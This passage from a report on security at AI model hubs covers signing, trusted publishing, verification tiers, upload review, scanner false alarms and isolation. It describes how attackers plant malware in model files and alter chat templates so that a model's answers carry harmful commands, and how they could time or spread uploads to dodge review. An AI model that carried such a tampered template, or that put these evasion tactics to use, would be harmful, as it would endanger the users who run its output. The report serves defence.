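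4. The software signs the manifest. One signature covers the weights, settings and other listed files, and it goes into a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
5. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Google (2025) says this stops an attacker from secretly giving different users different versions of a model. Publishers can also search the log for signatures they didn't make.
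6. Before loading the model, the user's software recalculates the digests, compares them with the manifest and checks that the signature belongs to the expected publisher.

Users have to check a model's signature before loading the model, because a malicious pickle file runs its harmful code as soon as it is loaded. The check would fail if an intruder on the hub's servers had changed a signed model's chat template.

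The user must also know which identity to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows a command in which the user enters the publisher's claimed identity and the login service that vouches for it. An attacker could put a command with their own identity on a fake model page, and a model they had signed would pass the check. The standard also allows publishers to use their own keys or certificates. In that case, users need a trustworthy way to get the public key.

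### Who signs models and who checks

Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Signed models have a badge, and anyone can check their signatures with a free tool. Under Nvidia's instructions, users download the certificate for this check from NGC too. Someone who downloads the model and the certificate together still has to trust NGC's servers, so it is safer to use a certificate saved from an earlier download.

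IBM signs models in its Granite family, but its *Signature verification* still describes the feature as experimental. To verify a signature, users have to install a separate program and run a command that includes an IBM email address.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that Google's security team built with Kaggle. The prototype signs each model during the normal upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and shows visitors a "signed" status. HiddenLayer, which helped write the standard, says Kaggle is adopting it, but OpenSSF describes an experiment and doesn't report how many models have been signed.

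Hugging Face has long supported signing commits, which are individual changes to a repository. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that the platform had no stated policy on signing. Users also had trouble checking signatures outside the website because Hugging Face did not publish all the necessary keys, as staff acknowledged in *Location of Public GPG Keys*. Signing is uncommon among programmers generally, and *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits.

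Even when software is signed, the tool that installs it may ignore the signature. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, asked AI coding assistants to install copies of six research software projects. Some copies had valid signatures or other evidence of origin, some had signatures from the wrong person, and some had nothing added. Assistants opened any of this evidence before installing in only 9 of 1,920 trials, and none ran a verification command, including the most capable model, which cost about $1 per trial.

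The assistants were installing from a copy that the user had given them, so they had less reason to be suspicious than if they had picked a package from a public registry. The study also covered software packages, not AI models. Still, forged signatures made no difference, which suggests that publishing more signatures would achieve little by itself. Shan concludes that the program running the assistant has to do the verification. The same reasoning applies to the libraries that download models, which could check signatures automatically and refuse a model whose signature doesn't match.

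### Signed originals and unsigned conversions

Many people run a GGUF conversion, often uploaded by another account, instead of the files the original developer signed. Converting a model changes nearly every byte of the weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches. Whoever converts the model can sign the new file, but that only proves who made it, and a dishonest person could alter the model before signing.

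An outsider could catch this by repeating the conversion and comparing the two files. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information to do this reliably. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them, but none of the 198 recorded the full build environment, including the compiler and its settings for decimal arithmetic. Small differences in rounding can change the finished file. The GGUF format has no field for this information, so a very low result was to be expected.

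The problem looks fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories of Qwen models, but the published information was not enough to reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After working out two missing details, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on a standard PC processor. They also found one compiler setting that gave identical results on every system they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

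If converters used that setting and published their inputs, anyone, including the hub, could check their work by repeating the conversion. A hobbyist could then earn trust without a famous name or a company domain. But repeating the conversion can't show that the original model was harmless.

### Trusted publishing

Large publishers often upload models through a build system, a service such as GitHub Actions that runs their scripts automatically. Traditionally, the build system stores an access token, a kind of password that works until someone revokes it, but such tokens can leak. MITRE ATLAS describes a case in which researchers found Hugging Face tokens on unprotected company servers and warned that thieves could use them to replace the companies' models. OpenAI's agents also found users' credentials in a public dataset in July 2026.

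Trusted publishing replaces a stored token with a temporary one. PyPI introduced it in 2023 (*Introducing Trusted Publishers*, 2023), and Hugging Face followed on June 8, 2026 (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026).

Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* describes how a model's owner can publish it from GitHub. The owner tells Hugging Face which GitHub repository may publish the model, and preferably which branch and script. When the script runs, GitHub issues a signed statement of where it is running. If this matches the owner's settings exactly, Hugging Face returns a token that works for one hour and can change only that model. These limits reduce the damage a stolen token can do.

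But control over the model now depends on the security of the GitHub repository. Posit's *Trusted publishing*, written for a different platform, warns that anyone who can change the authorised repository or run its scripts can publish. Trusted publishing also doesn't give users a signature to check, so it doesn't protect them if an intruder changes files on the hub's servers.

It also reveals less about a model than about ordinary software. A build system can often produce a software package directly from its source code, but a large model may come from weeks of training on other machines, and the build system may only upload the result. The hub can then trace the weights to the script that uploaded them, but not to the training that produced them.

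### The CISA and OpenSSF maturity levels

Cable and Steindler (2024), in *Principles for Package Repository Security*, set out what a well-run registry should offer. OpenSSF wrote the framework with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and it is voluntary, as CISA (2024) states. It has four levels, with level 0 meaning very little security. The requirements cover logins, publishing permissions, general features and the tools people use to download packages:

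| Level | Examples of what the registry does |
|---|---|
| 1: basic | Confirms email addresses, offers a second login step, acts against lookalike names and lets users pin versions |
| 2: moderate | Requires a second login step for critical packages, scans for malware and stops people from reusing a deleted package's name and version |
| 3: advanced | Requires a second login step for all publishers, issues short-lived tokens, supports records of how packages were built and keeps a public log of events |

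The authors call level 3 "more aspirational", especially for smaller registries.

A hub's security can be more advanced in some respects than in others. Hugging Face offers trusted publishing, a level 3 feature, but in 2025 Unit 42 demonstrated that deleted names there could be reused, which level 2 is meant to prevent.

These levels rate registries rather than publishers, and none requires a registry to confirm that an account belongs to the company it names. The framework was written for code packages and seems designed more to stop attackers from taking over genuine accounts than to stop impostors from opening new ones.

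### A tiered design

A hub could combine these measures into verification tiers, which give publishers more privileges as they pass more checks. The following design is an illustration:

| Tier | What the hub checks | What the publisher gains | Attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous account | Only the files, with automatic scans | Immediate publication, with a link that anyone can use | Malware that scanners miss, and new accounts after a ban |
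| Confirmed account | Email address, second login step and account age | A place in rankings once scans finish | Accounts that attackers prepare in advance, buy or steal |
| Verified organisation | Control of a web domain, with staff deciding disputes | A badge that shows the domain, and the right to invite that company's employees | Lookalike domains, dishonest insiders and malicious companies |
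| Signed release with a traceable build | A signature from the expected identity, and a record of the source and build | Acceptance by programs that load only signed models | Hijacked build systems, and harmful models from their real publisher |

ClawHub already has a minimum account age, and Hugging Face and GitHub verify organisations by domain. 5stars217 recommends requiring a second login step for popular repositories, and Cable and Steindler suggest requiring one for roughly the top 1% of packages by downloads.

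The top tier is the least developed. *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, lists signed records of a model's origin as a feature for future versions of OpenSSF's signing tool.

People in every tier can publish immediately, so the design limits an unknown publisher's audience more than their freedom to share. The second tier probably offers the best value, because a second login step is free or cheap for most people and protects well-known accounts from simple password theft.

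#### Stolen accounts

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 500 npm packages under their real names, according to *ToolFlood* (2026), a study of attacks on catalogues of tools for AI agents. A second login step and short-lived tokens would make such thefts harder.

Automatic signing by the hub is easier for publishers than signing models themselves, but it protects less against stolen accounts. In the Kaggle prototype, the hub signs whatever the account's owner uploads, so a thief who gets into the account would probably get a valid signature too. IBM signs with an identity outside the hub, so someone who had stolen only its hub account couldn't sign as IBM.

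Even the top tier can fail. In May 2026, attackers hijacked the release process of TanStack, a software project on npm, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The releases went through the project's trusted publisher, so they had valid records of origin, and a program that accepted anything with a valid record would have installed them.

One remedy is to make a person approve each release. According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, new configurations created since September 3, 2026 stage releases by default, and publishers must choose separately to allow direct publication. A hub could require a second person to approve releases of its most popular models. Large companies could do this easily, but a developer who works alone has no second person to approve a release.

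#### Malicious publishers with a badge

Web domains are cheap, and owning one doesn't show that a publisher is honest. The attacker behind the fake privacy filter could have bought a domain matching the account's name and perhaps earned a badge. Verification would have made the attack slightly more expensive and given investigators a registration record to follow. It would also slow down an attacker who needs many accounts, because each account would need its own domain.

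Domains can change hands as well. Cable and Steindler recommend that registries look for abandoned email domains, since anyone who buys one can receive the old owner's password resets. A hub should regularly check the domains behind its badges for the same reason, and remove a badge if its domain expires.

Verification also shouldn't replace scanning. A scanner that skipped verified publishers would make their accounts much more valuable to steal.

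#### Badges that users read as safety ratings

Siddiq and colleagues expect users to be less careful with verified publishers, much as people overestimated Keras's "safe mode".

A label such as "Controls ibm.com" is harder to misread than "Verified" with a check mark, and it lets people notice a lookalike domain. The hub could show the scan result separately, with its date. It should also send the domain and the dated scan result to the program that downloads the model.

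### Anonymity, cost and the power to verify

One objection to verification is that some people have good reasons to hide their names. A researcher may fear their government or employer, and 5stars217 published the impersonation attack under a pseudonym. The design lets such people publish, but they may struggle to find an audience if rankings favour verified companies.

Signing can partly make up for this because it doesn't require a legal name. The OpenSSF standard accepts a key that the publisher created themselves, so a pseudonymous developer can sign every release with the same key. Users can then check that a new model comes from the person whose earlier work they trusted. Signing through Sigstore is less suitable, since it can put the publisher's email address in a permanent public log. However, a developer who loses a self-made key has to build up trust again.

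Verification also costs small publishers more, relative to their means. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* lists requiring a second login step for all of an organisation's members as a paid feature. It also mentions a verified badge in connection with one of these paid settings, so it is unclear whether a small group can get one for free. Charging for protection makes little sense because a theft from a small but popular publisher can harm everyone who downloads its models.

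A hub could take on most of the expense and work itself. Cable and Steindler suggest that registries supply physical security keys to the publishers of critical packages where possible. Automatic signing would also save publishers work, though it protects poorly against stolen accounts. A registry can require signatures and still be open to the public, as Maven Central, a large registry for Java packages, has done since 2005.

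The hardest objection to answer is about who grants the badges. The social network Bluesky tried to share this power by letting other organisations verify accounts. *Onions in the ATmosphere* (2026) reports that Bluesky itself had still granted 6,694 of 7,835 verifications, or 85%. Nineteen other organisations, nearly all of them in journalism, had granted the rest, mainly to people connected to them. A hub that let universities verify their researchers might likewise do little for independent developers.

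If the sale goes through, Nvidia would gain this power on Hugging Face. It could delay a competitor's badge or make the requirements harder to meet, and either would do more harm if badges affected rankings. Domain checks limit the problem because a computer can apply them the same way to everyone, but staff would still have to settle disputes over names.

Signatures further limit the hub's power, since a publisher can create one without the hub's permission and users can check it with free software. But if Hugging Face's own library started to require signatures, the hub would choose the library's default list of accepted identities. Users should be able to change that list.

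## Reviewing uploads before they are published

Verified names and signatures show who released a model, but someone still has to examine the files to find out whether they are harmless. The largest hubs let people download files before anyone has examined them. A hub could instead hold new uploads until a program or a person has checked them.

### What hubs check today

Siddiq and colleagues compared the safeguards of five hubs as of October 2025:

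| Hub | Repositories | Check before publication | Scanning by the hub | Warnings and other protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | None | Malware, pickle files and secrets, plus outside scanners | File labels, page warnings, publisher badges and support for safetensors |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | None | None documented | Community guidelines |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | None | None documented | A warning about custom code after the download |
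| PyTorch Hub | 26 | Only for the official list | None documented | A prompt that asks whether to trust the repository |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | Maintainers review every contribution | None documented | Documentation of the reviewed code |

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* still listed the same kinds of scanning in July 2026. Hugging Face says a malware scan can take a few minutes but doesn't mention withholding the file in the meantime. The other four hubs may have changed their practices since the comparison. A hub could also scan uploads without documenting it, but ShadowPickle found no scan of its test uploads on ModelScope or OpenCSG.

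Only the two smallest hubs involve human reviewers. OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision software, has 16 repositories. PyTorch Hub's official list had 26, and developers submit a proposal to the PyTorch team to join it. But as Digregorio and colleagues point out, PyTorch's loading function accepts any public GitHub repository, so people can also load repositories that aren't on the reviewed list.

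Human review doesn't guarantee secure code either. Bandit, one of the tools Siddiq and colleagues used, flagged 12 of OpenMMLab's 16 repositories, compared with 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories that contain custom code. The comparison is unfair to OpenMMLab, because 86% of the findings there were a minor error-checking fault. But Bandit also found four places where the reviewed code loaded pickle data unsafely. The maintainers may have been checking mainly that contributions worked.

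Cloud catalogues are more selective, because the provider chooses what to list. In May 2025, Microsoft's catalogue offered more than ten thousand Hugging Face models, less than 1% of the hub. A listed model has not necessarily passed a security review, as the orphaned models in Google's catalogue showed. A company that uses only such a catalogue has to wait for the provider to add a new model. The catalogues can be this narrow because people can get everything else from an open hub.

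### Four options and who waits

**Full human review** would delay every publisher and everyone who wants a new model. Hobbyists who convert new models would suffer most. Hugging Face gains about 6,600 repositories a day. If each took 20 minutes to review, the hub would need 275 people working eight-hour shifts every day, including weekends, without counting changes to existing repositories. Twenty minutes is also too short to read a large amount of Python, and nobody can review a model's weights by reading them.

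**Requiring uploads to pass automated checks before publication** delays most publishers by minutes, but those whose files the scanner wrongly flags must wait for a person to review them. ClawHub already checks skills before listing them. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, a tool that could make such checks more accurate. It runs each model on a test machine, records the model's requests to the operating system, and raises an alarm only if it sees a harmful sequence, such as reading a password file and then sending data to an outside address. The median test took 12.3 seconds, not counting the download, and one copy of the program could process about 4,856 models a day. A few copies could therefore keep up with Hugging Face's new repositories, but the tests covered only files of up to 5 gigabytes, and many language models are larger.

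Scanning errors matter more when a scan decides whether a model is published. Hugging Face shows the most severe verdict from any of its scanners. In tests by Digregorio and colleagues, it therefore labelled a Keras model "Unsafe" even though the model's embedded function did nothing. If the labels had controlled publication, the hub would have blocked this harmless model and published two malicious Skops files that it had marked "Safe". Another scan stayed in the queue even after the researchers uploaded the file again. A hub would need a rule for uploads with unfinished scans or unsupported formats, and sending them to a human reviewer seems better than blocking or approving them automatically.

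The hub would also have to repeat the checks after every change. It could keep offering the last approved version while it checked the new one, so existing users would rarely notice the delay, but an urgent security fix would also have to wait.

**A waiting period with low visibility** applies only to new accounts. Their models would stay out of search results and rankings for, say, two weeks, but anyone with a link could download them immediately. This would not affect established publishers, but honest newcomers would lose part of their audience, possibly just when interest in their model was highest. A two-week period would have covered the whole Mir2k attack, since Hugging Face disabled the models within a week of the first upload.

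**Immediate publication with later removal** suits an open hub because it delays nobody, but the first people to download a model bear the risk. Ali and Case found one malicious model on Hugging Face within an hour of its upload, and it already had 126 downloads, though automated systems may account for many of them. Even a very fast removal comes after the first downloads, but holding the model for an hour before publishing it would have prevented all 126.

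### Why most alarms are false

The Malspark scan found five malicious repositories among the 226,310 on Hugging Face that contain GGUF files, according to Faisal. Suppose a hub checks all of these with a scanner that catches all five and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 5 + 0.01 × 226,305 alarms, or about 2,268. If a person needs 20 minutes to check each one, the results are:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Alarms | Share that are real | Time to check them all |
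|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2,268 | 0.22% | about 756 hours |
| 0.1% | about 231 | 2.2% | about 77 hours |

The error rates, the review time and the perfect detection are all assumptions. The count of five malicious repositories is a lower bound, because the scan may have missed some. If there were 50 and the scanner caught them all, 2.2% of the alarms would be real at the 1% error rate, but checking all the alarms would take 771 hours instead of 756, because almost all of them would still come from harmless files.

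More generally, if *m* of *N* uploads are malicious and the scanner catches them all but wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the others, the share of alarms that are real is *m* / (*m* + *f* × (*N* − *m*)). For half of the alarms to be real, *f* must be about equal to the share of uploads that are malicious, which here means one false alarm per 45,000 harmless repositories.

Existing scanners are nowhere near that. Ali and Case ran four of them on 10,000 recent Hugging Face models. Between them, the scanners flagged 565 models, of which the researchers confirmed 8 (1.4%) as malicious. They also flagged about 5.6% of the harmless models. A hub that used only the most accurate of the four would get fewer false alarms but might miss more attacks.

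ModelShield did better on false alarms, raising none on a separate set of 252 harmless models. That sample is too small to be conclusive, since a tool with a true false-alarm rate of 1% could easily get the same result. ModelShield also missed 3 of the 8 malicious models, and 37 of 84 in the separate test. Many of those 37 did nothing harmful when they ran, including 16 that only printed text. Others needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. The tool would probably have detected nothing unusual when loading Mir2k's models either, because loading them did not start the trojan.

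A large company could manage the 756 hours, which is about 19 weeks of work for one person. New uploads would be manageable too. With 6,600 repositories a day, a 1% error rate means about 66 false alarms and 22 hours of checking, or roughly three reviewers. The hub would need about 15 reviewers at the 5.6% error rate that Ali and Case measured. Keeping reviewers attentive is harder. In the GGUF example, a reviewer clears about 450 harmless repositories for every malicious one, and may well start approving them without looking properly.

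### Reviewing the riskiest uploads

A hub can improve these odds by limiting human review to the kinds of upload where attacks are more common or would do more damage. Suppose that 2% of the GGUF repositories met some risk criterion and that four of the five malicious ones were among them. The same scanner would raise about 49 alarms in that group, of which 8% would be real, and one person could check them in two days. The fifth malicious repository would get no human review.

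Three criteria seem useful:

- Popularity, because a mistake affects more people. Reviewers would also have to check later changes to the 200 or so models that account for half of all downloads.
- Code that runs on the user's computer. In the busiest month that Siddiq and colleagues measured, people created 4,898 Hugging Face repositories with custom code. At 20 minutes each, that is about 1,630 hours, or the work of ten full-time reviewers. The real number could be lower, because many people who adapt a model probably copy the developer's Python unchanged. The hub could recognise an approved file by its digital fingerprint and skip it.
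- A new account. The attacker in JFrog's November case used one, and so did Mir2k. Most new accounts are presumably honest, so a hub might send their uploads to a reviewer only if they also contain code or a chat template that differs from the original model's.

Together, these criteria would have selected most of the uploads described earlier. The fake privacy filter was popular and included a script, and the fake Qwen2 models contained Python. Mir2k's models had neither large audiences nor Python files, so they would have been selected only for combining a new account with an altered template. Uploads from a hijacked famous account would still be reviewed because the account was popular, even though it was old and trusted.

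Attackers would adapt to each criterion. They could prepare accounts months in advance or steal old ones. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Mir2k created 14 repositories on the first day, 12 of them empty placeholders named after models expected soon. If a hub measured a repository's age from its creation, an attacker could let placeholders like these age and fill them later. The hub should restart the waiting period when the first real files arrive.

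Attackers can also wait until a review is over. Mir2k added the malicious templates only after uploading the models, so a single check at upload would have missed them. A hub would need to review changes to code, templates and weights, but could ignore spelling corrections on the model's page.

Popularity is harder to exploit, because an attacker who buys fake downloads also attracts a reviewer. To stay unnoticed, the attacker would have to spread the malware over many repositories with few downloads each. An attacker could also inflate the downloads of hundreds of harmless models to overload the reviewers. To limit the damage, the hub should keep unreviewed models out of its rankings even when the review queue is long.

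Random checks of the remaining uploads would make the system less predictable, but they would rarely catch anything. At a rate of one malicious repository in 45,000, a reviewer who examined 20 random GGUF repositories a day would find one about every six years.

### Running every download in isolation

Users could instead assume that any model might be malicious and run it where it can do little harm. In a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) with no passwords, private files or internet access, a reverse shell cannot connect to the attacker and code that steals passwords has none to take. This works even if every scanner has missed the attack. It also reduces openness less than any form of review, because anyone can still publish anything immediately.

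Kaggle relies partly on isolation. Digregorio and colleagues found no documented malware scanning of its models, but many people run them in Kaggle's online notebooks, which are isolated from their computers. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer loses that protection. None of the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues studied offered complete isolation for custom code.

Models that only turn an input into an answer are the easiest to isolate. Once downloaded, they need a processor, memory and the user's input, but no internet connection. A loading library could block internet access by default and ask the user before allowing it. Some models would then stop working, because their code fetches other files while it loads. Siddiq and colleagues also found developers who could not deploy models with custom code on commercial hosting services, partly because those services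 restrict such code. If people often run into such errors, many will turn the protection off.

Isolation is less useful for agents, which need access to files and accounts to do their work. ThreatRoundup recommends a disposable virtual machine for any agent that can run commands. This protects the owner's computer, but the agent can still misuse any accounts the owner lets it access. A cryptocurrency miner inside the virtual machine can also use the graphics processor, although it earns nothing without internet access.

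Isolation also does not help when the harm is in the model's answer. If someone ran one of Mir2k's models in a virtual machine but pasted the command from its answer into their normal desktop, the command would have run outside the virtual machine's protection. The attack would still have failed if the model file existed only in the virtual machine.

The main weakness of isolation is that each user has to set it up. A company can require it for all its staff, but a beginner who wants to chat with a new model probably won't know how. Review at the hub protects beginners too, so isolation can reduce the need for review but not replace it.

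Both measures could also make people less careful. In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 respondents said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners. A "reviewed" label would probably have a stronger effect, so the hub should show which version the reviewer examined and what they checked.

### Publishers who go elsewhere

Strict rules can drive publishers to sites with less protection. Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs with documented scanning, so a hobbyist who moved from there to OpenCSG or ModelScope to avoid a delay might leave their users worse off. The number of publishers who would move probably depends on the length of the delay. Few would give up the largest audience to save ten minutes, but a week's delay would matter to someone who wants to be first to publish a converted model.

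Less protected sites are not necessarily more dangerous today. Ali and Case scanned 105,000 models from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, all uploaded in the same six weeks of spring 2026. They found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face and none on the other two. At Hugging Face's rate, they would have found about 12 on ModelScope and 4 on Kaggle. Attackers seem to prefer the hub with the most users, and they would probably follow if those users moved. The evidence is limited because the team describes only two of the 41 as real-world malware, and some of the others may have been researchers' tests.

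Models also spread to other sites without any new rule. The number of custom-code repositories on OpenCSG rose suddenly to 3,863 in August 2024, which Siddiq and colleagues attribute to a feature for copying repositories from elsewhere in bulk. KIberblick found that the malicious timdedid model was still available on Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled it.

A hub can reduce the incentive to leave by delaying a model's appearance in search results and rankings instead of its publication. The publisher can then share a working link within minutes, once the automated checks have passed. Hubs could also exchange the digital fingerprints of files they have removed for malware. Automatically comparing uploads with these fingerprints would have caught the Ollama copy. An attacker could avoid a match by changing a single byte, but would have to do so for every new copy.
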